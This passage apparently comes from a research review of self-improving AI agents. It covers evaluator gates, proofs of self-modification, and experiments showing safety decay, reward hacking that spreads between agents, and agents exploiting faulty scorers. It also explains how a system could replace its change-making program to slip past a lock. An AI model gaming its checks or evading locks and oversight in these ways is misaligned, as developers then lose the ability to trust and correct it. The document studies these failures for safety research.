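Hiding the evaluator can also keep its scores informative. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), exposing the evaluator's code raised scores by 0.093 on the original tests but by only 0.009 on new kinds of tests.

These results concern limits on people as well as on the system. Someone who steals a copy of the gate can query it as often as they like, then plant a proposal or training task designed to pass the original.

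A gate that consults a human reviewer falls outside the theorem, which covers only procedures that a computer can carry out and that always finish. The proof relies on q running the gate as part of its own program, which q can't do if the gate includes a person. Moser and colleagues call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole", since it allows for judgements from outside the automated loop. Being outside the theorem doesn't make human reviewers sound or complete. They can miss faults, and a proposer may learn from their past decisions what they tend to approve.

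### Tests with a time limit

Automated gates can regain both guarantees if the developer limits what they have to evaluate. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, T, and the developer also limits the number of candidates and the time allowed for generating each one. The gate can then run every candidate for up to T steps and choose one that scores higher than the current program. It always finishes, chooses only candidates with a higher measured score, and always chooses one if the list contains any.

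The program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, and the gate may spend T steps on each candidate. So q cannot finish within T steps, and it scores 0.

However, both guarantees now apply to the measured score, which can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues prove this with a series of programs that become fast at some tasks and lose the ability to do others. For example, suppose the evaluator gives the coding agent one bug of each of six types, with a limit of ten minutes per bug. The original version can repair all six but needs eleven minutes for each, so it gets no credit. Each update makes the agent fast at one type of bug and unable to repair another.

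| Version | Repairs within ten minutes | Repairs in eleven minutes | Cannot repair | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises from 0 to 1, 2 and then 3. Meanwhile the true score falls from 6 to 5, 4 and then 3. Nobody attacks the system, and no version reads or changes the evaluator, so locking and hiding it would make no difference.

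The agent's goal doesn't have to change either. It may still be trying to repair bugs, so the decline isn't necessarily goal drift, although a developer who watched only the true score might suspect it. The example shows that such a decline is possible, but not how often it happens in real systems.

The method of Sun and colleagues would not prevent the decline, because it guards against improvements due to luck on a particular set of tests, and here every improvement in the measured score is real. The improvement would appear again on fresh bugs of the same six types as long as the time limit stayed at ten minutes.

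A longer test would reveal the loss. If the developer allowed twelve minutes per bug, the original version would score 6 and the version after update 2 would score 4. Running the longer test on every proposal might be too slow, so Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for each round and using a longer one occasionally. The developer could then restore the original if somebody had kept a copy. More frequent checks leave less time for losses to build up, but a twelve-minute test still misses anything that takes the agent longer. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests, so developers have a reason to keep that schedule secret.

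### Accepting only proved improvements

A gate could instead demand a mathematical proof that a change is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving program on this principle. It starts with a problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its environment, its own initial code and its utility function u. The search program looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that

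u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching).

The machine makes the rewrite only after finding such a proof. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the search might find later, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement when it would do better to wait. Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite is optimal in this sense if the axioms are consistent and the developer can express the utility function formally.

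This design uses almost no locks and relies on a standard of proof to prevent bad changes. A rewrite can replace the problem solver and even the search program. Only a few items that belong to the hardware, such as the clock and the incoming data, stay out of reach. The machine can also change its utility function, but only if the change is provably better by the old one, much as a realistic agent judges changes to its goal.

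But it also rejects every improvement that it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind is sound but misses infinitely many real improvements. With their simple score, q can improve on p only if p fails to output 1, and p might fail by running forever. No amount of watching p can establish that it will never stop, and no fixed set of axioms can prove this for every program that runs forever.

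The value of the proofs also depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber notes that if the highest reward comes from endlessly repeating one simple action, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. It would have proved that the change was an improvement according to its utility function, even if its developers had wanted something else.

An agent also has difficulty proving that a modified version of itself will reason correctly. A consistent formal system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own soundness, so the agent can't fully verify even its current reasoning, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that under certain assumptions an agent can still justify minor changes that leave most of its design intact. *Paradoxes of rational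 agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. A lock could therefore make proof easier, because the agent would have less to prove about the parts that stay the same.

Some practical systems use estimates in place of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, for example, describes a coding agent that estimates how promising its possible self-modifications are. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how many safe changes a gate would accept if it judged safety by estimates. The gate accepts or rejects each change based on features that safe and unsafe changes partly share. Suppose the developer allows it to accept at most one unsafe change, on average, over a million proposals, even if all of them are unsafe. In Scrivens's example,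 the best possible gate under this limit would accept only about 87 out of a million safe changes, compared with about 500,000 for a gate that proves safety.

The exact gap depends on how much the safe and unsafe changes overlap. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. Scrivens tested the approach on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, by changing only a small set of added numbers. With about 147,000 of these numbers, the guarantee depended on an estimate of how sensitive the model was to changes. Without that estimate, the guarantee held only for 17,408 numbers or fewer.

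### Denying a system access to its own source

A developer could also try to prevent self-modification by hiding the system's source from it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) claim in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a system needs access to its whole source for what they call complete directed self-modification. This is the ability to write any content anywhere in its source, leave everything else unchanged, and still be able to do the same afterwards. "Directed" means that the system works out the change itself. For a language model, the source includes the weights.

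The argument starts with an edit that changes nothing. The new version must match the old one symbol by symbol, so a system that writes it out must be able to reproduce every part of itself. It can't store a complete literal copy, because the copy would be as long as the whole program and wouldn't fit inside it. Instead, it needs a description of its working parts and machinery that expands the description into the full source.

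The theorem assumes that nobody supplies the source from outside and that the changes are not random mutations. The first condition matters for access restrictions because a system that uses a published model and has an internet connection might download its own weights, even if its developer has blocked it from reading the local copy.

If the theorem applies, a system that cannot read part of its source cannot completely control its own modification. This barrier is weaker than it sounds, partly because the proof assumes that the system writes out its entire successor. A program that edits a file in place does not have to reproduce the other files. With write permission, the coding agent could overwrite a file it had never read, though it would have little idea what the change would do. The developer therefore has to deny write permission for a part as well as read permission.

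A system can also improve itself by changing only some of its parts. The coding agent improved its repairs by adding one line to its instructions, without access to its weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite Gödel Agent, which rewrites the code around its language model but not the model itself, as an example of partial self-modification.

A system can also help build a successor without reading its own source. It could write a training program, prepare the data and train a different model, a version of the workaround that Omohundro expected from a system averse to changing itself. Sun and colleagues note that agents already automate parts of post-training, the stage that adapts a language model after its initial training. To prevent this, a developer would have to limit the system's access to computing power, training data and other models, because hiding its current weights would not be enough.

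Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that a system with the right self-describing structure and the power to rewrite all of its source can reach any other program through some finite series of changes. This includes programs without the original safety rules. A rule is therefore guaranteed to survive only if something the system cannot write to, such as the hardware or a separate program, enforces it.

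The proof shows only that such a series exists. It uses an evaluator that accepts everything and has the system try possible texts one by one until it reaches the right one. A real evaluator would block many of these steps, but if the system can change the evaluator's code, an accepted edit could stop the evaluator from blocking anything.

The proof also describes how a system can replace the program that makes its changes while that program is running. The system stores the replacement as inactive data, changes the setting that determines which program runs next, and then overwrites the old program. Locking only the old program would prevent the last step, but by then the replacement would already be in control. In the coding agent, write-protecting the meta agent's file would achieve little if the agent could edit the configuration file that determines which meta agent the harness runs.

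## Experiments: safety loss in agents that learn from their own output

The proofs show that a gate can accept changes that make a system worse, but not how often this happens. Since 2025, researchers have studied this by testing an agent's safety, letting it improve itself on ordinary tasks, and testing it again. In most of these experiments nobody attacks the agent while it learns, so any decline in safety happens without misuse.

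*Your Agent May Misevolve* covers the widest range of methods. It defines "misevolution" as self-improvement that has unintended and harmful results, and tests for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer). The models tested date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind current ones.

### Weights: training on harmless problems

In a training method called Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. A Python interpreter checks the solutions, so the training needs no outside data. Researchers gave four models built on Qwen2.5 the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, both before and after this training. They also gave the two coding models 160 requests for malware from the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

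| Model | Safe responses to HarmBench | Refusals of malware requests |
|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | not tested |
| General, 14 billion weights | 64.8% → 57.0% | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion weights | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion weights | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The general decline was moderate, but refusals of malware requests almost disappeared, perhaps because the models had spent their training writing code.

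The researchers also ran the training for 200 steps on the two smaller models and repeated HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually over the whole run. A gate that compared each version only with the one before it would probably have missed the loss, because safety fell so little at each step.

The problems the models invented contained nothing harmful, so filtering the training data would not have helped. When the researchers instead trained the smaller coding model to imitate its own correct solutions, its rate of safe responses fell even further, to 52.25%. They suspect that training for performance overwrites safety training that was already shallow, though they call this experiment preliminary.

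Safety also declined in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks that suit its current ability. On 140 risky tasks, its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Some of this increase may reflect greater skill, since the agent also became much better at ordinary tasks. But it also stopped refusing some harmful instructions that it had refused before the training.

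### Memory: useful lessons and bad ones

The largest fall in refusals came from an agent whose weights never changed. SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 real software problems three times and stored the strategies it learned. Its success rate on the problems rose from 46% to 60%. After this process, its refusal rate on the malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

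The two tests also used different prompts. Before the agent had memories, the prompt described it only as a helpful coding assistant. Once it had memories, a longer prompt encouraged it to use strategies from earlier successful tasks. That encouragement alone could have made the agent more likely to comply, much as a formatting change removed many refusals in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A test with the longer prompt and no memories would have separated the two effects.

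In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent learned from its customers' ratings over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It had then learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

For a more systematic test, the researchers wrote sets of memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. None of the seven models tested acted unsafely without the memories. With them, in one run, a judge model classified Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour as unsafe in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5's in 14. In one medical case, an agent told a person with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing, because reassurance had received good ratings before.

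The paper describes the refunds as goal drift, in which an agent moves from answering questions to maximising scores. But the instructions in the customer-service cases defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so the agent may have been pursuing the goal it was given. In that case, the fault lay with the evaluator, and preventing the agent from editing its goal would not have helped.

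### Tools and workflows: safe parts, unsafe combinations

The researchers tested tools that agents write for themselves by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and encouraged the agent to write a reusable tool. In the second, the same tool could be dangerous, for instance because the new archive contained a file designed to overwrite part of the operating system. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The experiment didn't compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves, so this figure doesn't show whether they became less safe.

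In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving how a system based on Qwen2.5-72B solved coding problems. The resulting workflow asked the model for three solutions and then had it choose one. The refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The selection step in this harmless-looking workflow tended to choose detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a refusal. Suppose each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step always chose a compliant answer when there was one. The system would then refuse only when all three attempts were refusals, which would happen 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time. This is close to the measured 5.6%, although real attempts at the same request are not independent. The system can therefore become much less safe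 even if the model itself is just as likely to refuse as before.

### Newer models and a paired comparison

A before-and-after test can't always show whether self-improvement caused a failure or the agent would have failed anyway. Das and colleagues addressed this in September 2026 by running each self-improving agent alongside one that could not change itself. They used three newer models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

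Both agents acted as personal assistants in a sandbox with 89 files about a fictional person, including her emails, bank records and medical appointments. The self-improving agent first did a series of ordinary tasks and could edit its instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then stopped further edits and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete without doing anything unsafe.

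The self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the agents that could not change failed none. The gap would be much smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tests that the unchanging agent passed, then repeatedly rewrote the tasks to find cases where only the self-improving agent failed.

A fairer comparison counts every version of the tasks that the search tried. The self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, compared with 833, or 24%, for the others. The difference is too large to be chance, but because these attempts came from a search for failures, the rates don't measure how often a typical user would encounter them.

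Kimi K2.5 failed 61% of the selected tests, Grok 4.3 failed 41% and GPT 5.6 Luna failed 30%. Agents that edited their tools failed more often than those that edited their instructions or memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the user asked, when it should have hidden them by default. Self-improvement also raised the agents' completion rate on these tasks from 36% to 47%, so a gate based only on task completion would have allowed it overall.

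In another case, an agent that had been filling in insurance forms wrote itself a permanent instruction to include full membership numbers in all such paperwork. It later included the user's insurance and bank account numbers in a note to a friend about dinner. The user had asked for those details to be included, but the agent that could not change itself still responded safely. The self-improving agent may have lost some of its judgement about when to withhold information, without acquiring a new goal.

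A judge model linked each of the 316 failures to an earlier edit, but the paired comparison shows only that self-improvement as a whole made a difference. To prove that a particular edit caused a failure, the researchers would have to remove only that edit, a test they left to future work.

Safety decay therefore still occurs in models from 2026, though the fairer comparison suggests a smaller effect than the headline figures do. None of the three models is among the strongest now available, so the size of the effect in stronger models is unknown.

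### Measuring a change in goals

None of these tests measures an agent's goals directly. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct measure, the Goal Drift Index. It combines changes in the meaning of a system's answers (weighted 0.38), their statistical distribution (0.29), their structure (0.21) and their vocabulary (0.12). The researchers derived the weights from examples that people had labelled as drift.

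The researchers used the index on Qwen3-8B, a small model, while it revised its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and factual questions for up to 20 rounds. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35, below the warning threshold of 0.44. Yet the answers to the factual questions broke the researchers' rules 170 times, and 91 of those violations were fabrications. The paper gives two different figures for the share of tasks on which the answers settled down, 27.5% and 91.5%, so its results warrant some caution.

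Despite its name, the index measures changes in text. It could rise sharply if the coding agent replaced a clumsy repair with an elegant one without any change in its goal, yet it would barely move if the agent changed one character to disable a test. None of these experiments on self-improvement set two goals against each other in a way that rules out other explanations, so although they are good evidence of safety decay, they are weak evidence of goal drift.

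### Repairing the damage

*Your Agent May Misevolve* also reports several attempts to restore safety.

| What had changed | Repair | Before self-improvement | After self-improvement | After the repair | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safety training on 1,000 examples | 64.0% safe | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory | Telling the agent to treat memories only as references | 99.4% refused | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
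| Workflow | Telling the selection step to avoid unsafe answers | 36.3% refused | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

None of the repairs restored the original level of safety. The memory repair at least caused little loss of capability, since the agent still solved 60% of its software problems. The safety training required outside data and human supervision, which reduces the system's autonomy. The workflow repair worked only if someone first found the faulty step.

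Das and colleagues monitored an agent's written reasoning with a statistical classifier followed by a second language model. For Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed edits to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed edits to tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the code of a tool it calls.

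Another option is to undo the change, but *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) argues that this may fail if the change has already affected other parts of the system. Tallam gave an agent running on gpt-4.1-mini a file that described it as careful and open about uncertainty, then rewrote the file to describe it as quick and decisive. With the new file in place, the agent stored memories from conversations in which users asked for fast answers with few caveats. Tallam then restored the original file but kept the memories.

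A judge model scored the agent's decisiveness on five difficult workplace decisions, using a scale from 1 to 7. The score was 2.0 with the original file, 7.0 with the new file and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained. But the memories recorded what users had explicitly requested, and an agent that kept the original file throughout might have become more decisive after the same conversations. Tallam did not test this, so the experiment can't show that the temporary file caused the lasting change. It is also very preliminary because it used only five tasks and one small model.

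The experiment shows that restoring one file doesn't necessarily restore an agent's behaviour. It didn't test a complete restoration, in which the developer also returns the memory to its earlier state. A complete restoration requires copies of every part the system can change, stored where the system can't alter them.

### How one agent's cheating affects others

Many current systems have several agents that read each other's work, so bad behavior may spread from one agent to others without anyone editing them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on GPT 5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

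When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the automated check had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In one experiment without a planted cheat, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammates' work. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

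Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. A rejected solution still shows other agents how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the system accepted a cheat, but 82% of agents still cheated when the warning appeared alongside an accepted one.

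Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is only an association, because agents with a cheating neighbour may have differed in other ways. The experiments that changed only what an agent saw are direct evidence of cause.

Other results suggest that the effect may not last or apply to every model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted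 cheat.

These experiments suggest that restricting what the system can read could be useful. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes studying whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. The agents' weights were fixed, so the experiments don't show that cheating becomes a permanent part of a self-improving system.

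### What limits on outsiders could have prevented

Access tiers and theft protection could not have prevented safety decay that occurred without an attacker or a stolen copy. But some experiments involved material from outside the system, which a developer could have restricted.

| Route | Material from outside | What restricting it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Training on self-invented problems | None | Nothing |
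| Memories of software repairs | Harmless problems from a public benchmark | Removed the material that the agent learned from |
| Customer-service memories | Requests and ratings from simulated customers | Prevented the bad lesson, but only by excluding ordinary feedback |
| Tools that the agent writes | Ordinary requests | Little, since the agent made the mistakes itself |
| Downloaded tools | Public code with hidden malware | Kept the malware out |
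| Workflow changes | Harmless coding problems | Removed the problems used to improve the workflow |
| Edits by personal assistants | Ordinary requests and feedback | Reduced the pressure to make unsafe edits, but also the opportunity to learn |
| Cheating among agents | Usually a cheat planted by the researcher | Prevented the planted cheats, but not those that arose without them |

Downloaded tools are the clearest case for a restriction. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes an experiment in which malicious code was hidden in eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and agents were asked to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.28% of the time. Telling it to check whether a project was safe raised the refusal rate to 69%, which still let almost a third of the malicious samples through. A sandbox that prevented the agent from downloading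 unvetted code would have blocked them all, provided that the vetting worked.

Restricting outsiders' access can also reduce the harm from safety decay. An agent that no longer tends to refuse malware requests is less dangerous if only trusted staff can use it. But its safety has still declined, and staff may be exposed to other failures, such as leaked personal information or insecure tools.

### Does isolation make safety decay worse?

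Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a group of agents cannot continuously improve itself, stay completely isolated and remain safe all at once. If this applied to sandboxes and air gaps, a developer who used them to prevent misuse might be making a gradual loss of safety inevitable.

Their definition of isolation is quite different, however. Let Θₜ be the state of all the agents in round t, and let π* be the outputs that an ideally safe system would produce by human standards, with their probabilities. The system is isolated if

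P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ).

Isolation here means that the agents' next state depends on human standards only through what their current state already contains. In practice, nobody gives the agents any new information about what people consider safe. Agents that a laboratory kept behind an air gap but corrected every day would not be isolated in this sense. Agents with full internet access could be, if nothing they learned from it reflected human standards.

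The first step of the argument is that an isolated system can't gain information about human standards:

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ).

Here *I* is the amount of information the system's state contains about those standards. The inequality means *I* can't increase, but it can stay the same, as it would in a system that kept an intact copy of its original state. A system that has this information may still behave unsafely.

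Wang and colleagues consider safe but rare behaviour to argue that safety declines. If agents train on 1,000 of their own outputs in each round, and a certain kind of refusal appears in one output in a thousand on average, the chance that none of the 1,000 outputs contains it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. When that happens, nothing in that round's training data directly reinforces the refusal.

The argument then assumes that a behaviour becomes less likely, on average, whenever it and similar behaviours are missing from the training data. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, which is plausible because the models trained on their own coding problems lost refusals in this way. But the assumption may not hold for every system or training method, so the formal conclusion is only that isolated self-improvement "typically" reduces safety, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title.

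Another problem is that the safety measure counts any departure from the ideal mixture of outputs, including a loss of variety among safe ones. If an agent began to refuse every harmful request with the same sentence, its measured safety could fall even though it had done nothing unsafe.

Wang and colleagues let groups of agents running on Qwen3-8B improve themselves for 20 rounds, then tried to provoke harmful answers with an automated attack. For agents that retrained their weights, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. It rose more slowly for agents that only accumulated memories, although their factual accuracy fell faster. The paper reports no comparison with similar agents that received human correction, so the results can't show that isolation caused the decline. Its other evidence is selected conversations from Moltbook, an online social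 network for AI agents, which is not an air-gapped system.

Several of the proposed remedies would work behind an air gap. The developer could filter the training data with fixed safety rules, regularly compare the agents with a stored copy of the original model, and restore that copy if the agents had changed too much. Human reviewers could also examine samples on site. An air gap makes correction harder only if the developer relies on people or data outside it and has no safe way to bring corrections in.

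## Experiments: self-improving agents with some components locked

The experiments on safety decay mainly measured how an agent's behaviour changed, not the effect of preventing it from editing some of its parts. In a few research systems, the agent may rewrite some of its code but is explicitly barred from rewriting the rest, so their results are more direct evidence of what such a lock achieves.

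The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming tasks. Hyperagents is its successor. The Infinity Machine, from October 2026, is an agent for research problems whose answers a program can check.

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task agent's prompts and tools | system may change | system may change | system may change |
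| Instructions for deciding what to improve | locked | system may change | system may change |
| Rule for choosing which version to build on | locked | locked in the main experiments | locked |
| Evaluator | locked | locked | locked, though in one mode an agent writes it first |
| Weights of the language model | frozen | frozen | frozen |

### One round of Hyperagents

A run of Hyperagents starts from a very simple program. Its task agent makes a single call to a language model and returns the answer. Its meta agent can run commands and edit files, and has essentially a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. Each round has four steps.

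1. The harness picks one or more earlier versions as parents.
2. The parent's meta agent reads the code and past results, then rewrites whatever it likes in the program, including itself.
3. The evaluator tries the new version on a few tasks and, if it does well enough, on the rest.
4. The harness adds the new version to an archive, provided that it runs at all.

There is no strict gate here. A version with a poor score stays in the archive and can still become a parent, with a probability proportional to

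w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the version's score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of working versions already built on it. Suppose the archive holds three versions with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so m is 0.5. If the best has three children and the others have none, the weights are 0.18, 0.50 and 0.27, and the harness picks the second-best version just over half the time. This keeps the search varied, but it also means that a version with a hidden fault can have descendants without ever having the top score.

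The system can edit its prompts, tools, memory, error handling, and the number and order of its model calls. It cannot edit the evaluator, the task data, the model's weights, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues locked these parts for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They also ran the code in a sandbox that limited time, memory and computing power and had no general internet access.

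*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, gives another reason to keep an evaluator outside the loop. A verifier that judged changes to itself could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting any better. Zhou, Yang and colleagues therefore call for an independent evaluator that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. Hyperagents meets this requirement only for its final test. The meta agent reads the results on the training tasks because it needs them to find out what went wrong, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it could still learn to game those tasks.

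### What it costs to lock the meta agent

In one set of experiments, Hyperagents predicted which research papers a conference had accepted and wrote reward functions for training a simulated robot. Over 100 rounds, its test score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on the paper task and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the robot task. The first version scored zero on the paper task only because its answers were in the wrong format, so the gain there overstates the progress.

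Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original meta agent locked, so that it could rewrite the task agent but not the improvement procedure. The scores were 0.0 and 0.213. The locked layer was almost empty, so these results may overstate how much locking the upper layer hurts performance. They also tested a DGM whose locked instructions they had adapted by hand to the two tasks. It scored 0.590 and 0.348, and with only five runs per method, neither difference from Hyperagents was statistically significant.

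That version of the DGM locks only the step that decides what to improve. The coding agent that carries out the changes can still rewrite itself, so this isn't a test of a completely locked meta agent. It does suggest that a developer can lock part of the upper layer with little downside beyond the human labour involved, if people have designed that part well and keep adapting it to new kinds of work.

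### Copying the meta agent

Zhang and colleagues wanted to find out which layer held the ability to improve. They took systems that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and moved parts of them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They then kept the meta agent fixed and allowed 50 rounds of changes to the task agent. They measured the gain as the best new task agent's test score minus the starting task agent's score.

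| What the researchers moved | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both agents | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Moving only the meta agent gave nearly all of the benefit. During its earlier runs, it had built a tool for tracking scores across versions and a memory of which changes had worked, and both are useful for almost any task.

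This makes the meta agent the layer of the harness most worth protecting from copying. The task agent is a tool for one kind of work, but a thief could use the meta agent to build tools for other kinds, including work the developer would refuse to support. The meta agent is also only code and text, which makes it much smaller than a set of weights.

This evidence has several weaknesses. The starting score was again 0.0 because of the answer format, so part of the 0.620 gain came from learning how to present a grade. The task agent's interval is so wide that moving the agent may sometimes help a great deal. The experiment used five runs and only one new task.

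The advantage also shrank with time. When the whole system could rewrite itself for 200 rounds, it reached 0.640 from a transferred start and 0.610 from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who stole the meta agent would have saved some time and computing power, but would not have gained an ability that was otherwise out of reach. Theft was not a concern in this case because Zhang and colleagues published their code. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a meta agent that took months of expensive runs to develop.

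A stolen meta agent also needs a capable model to run it. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tried to run the original Hyperagents on three models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but got only empty or broken changes and had to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. Access tiers for strong models may therefore give some protection even after the harness has leaked, although it will weaken as downloadable models improve.

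### A protected kernel and a hidden grade

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system with a stricter boundary. Its editable part, the "genome", contains the prompts, tools, skills, stored advice and the meta agent's own procedure. Its protected part, the "kernel", contains the scorers, hidden data, archive, budget and gate. The rule for separating them is that agents may change anything they could legitimately want to change, but nothing that would let them alter their own scores.

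The agents that search for solutions see only a public score. When a task has hidden data, the kernel grades each solution on that data in a separate sandbox, and only the hidden grade counts as the result. The kernel also keeps its own record of what the agents ran instead of relying on their reports.

A change to the system itself has to satisfy four conditions before it takes effect:

- It alters at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and leaves every kernel file identical to the last byte.
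- It does not lower the score by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, one of which the developer keeps separate as a check.
- It costs at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current version.
- If it raises the score by more than 0.3, it waits for a person to review it.

Most gates treat a larger gain as better, but the last condition treats a sudden jump as a warning that the evaluator may be exploitable. The rule would also catch harmless changes. For example, it could have paused the Hyperagents run for human review when the system learned the right answer format and its score rose above zero.

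The gate graded only one change that the system had written for itself, which consisted of four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the second, but the gate rejected the change because it made the cost 2.02 times as high. Every result in the paper therefore comes from the unmodified system, and Ganesan writes, "Self-improvement has not yet earned its name in our data." The rule about large gains never came into play.

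The Infinity Machine provides evidence about how capable agents behave when their evaluator is wrong and they cannot change it, but not about whether locks prevent goal drift over many rounds.

### Flawed verifiers behind a working lock

In six days the system improved on published results for four open problems in quantum information. In that time its agents exploited faulty scoring rules four times, usually within one round.

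One task was to find the smallest neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. An agent with a five-parameter network lowered the count to one by writing the other four parameters into the program as constants, which the parameter counter ignored. On another task, a partial-credit formula gave 0.813 to an invalid candidate for a quantum code and 0.80 to a valid one.

The other two cases came from a search for planets in measurements of starlight. A planet dims a star slightly when it passes in front of it. The first version of the verifier accepted dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot dim by more than 100%. The second version did not limit the credit for some kinds of event, so an agent submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs. According to Ganesan, two of the project's verifiers were exploitable for a full round before they were repaired.

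Hiding some of the data gave little protection against the first planet-hunting fault. When Ganesan rescored the same list of claims with stricter rules, the public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75. Hidden data can help catch claims that fit only the visible observations, but faulty scoring rules distort the scores on both sets.

In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their notes or final message, so reading these would have revealed it. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or leave a sandbox, but did not systematically search the records for such attempts.

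The most instructive failure involved no exploit. In the system's autonomous mode, an agent chooses the problem and writes the verifier, which the kernel then locks. In one run the problem was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, where the record is 180. The agent got the direction of the scale wrong, so a network with x comparisons received

(x − 175) / (186 − 175).

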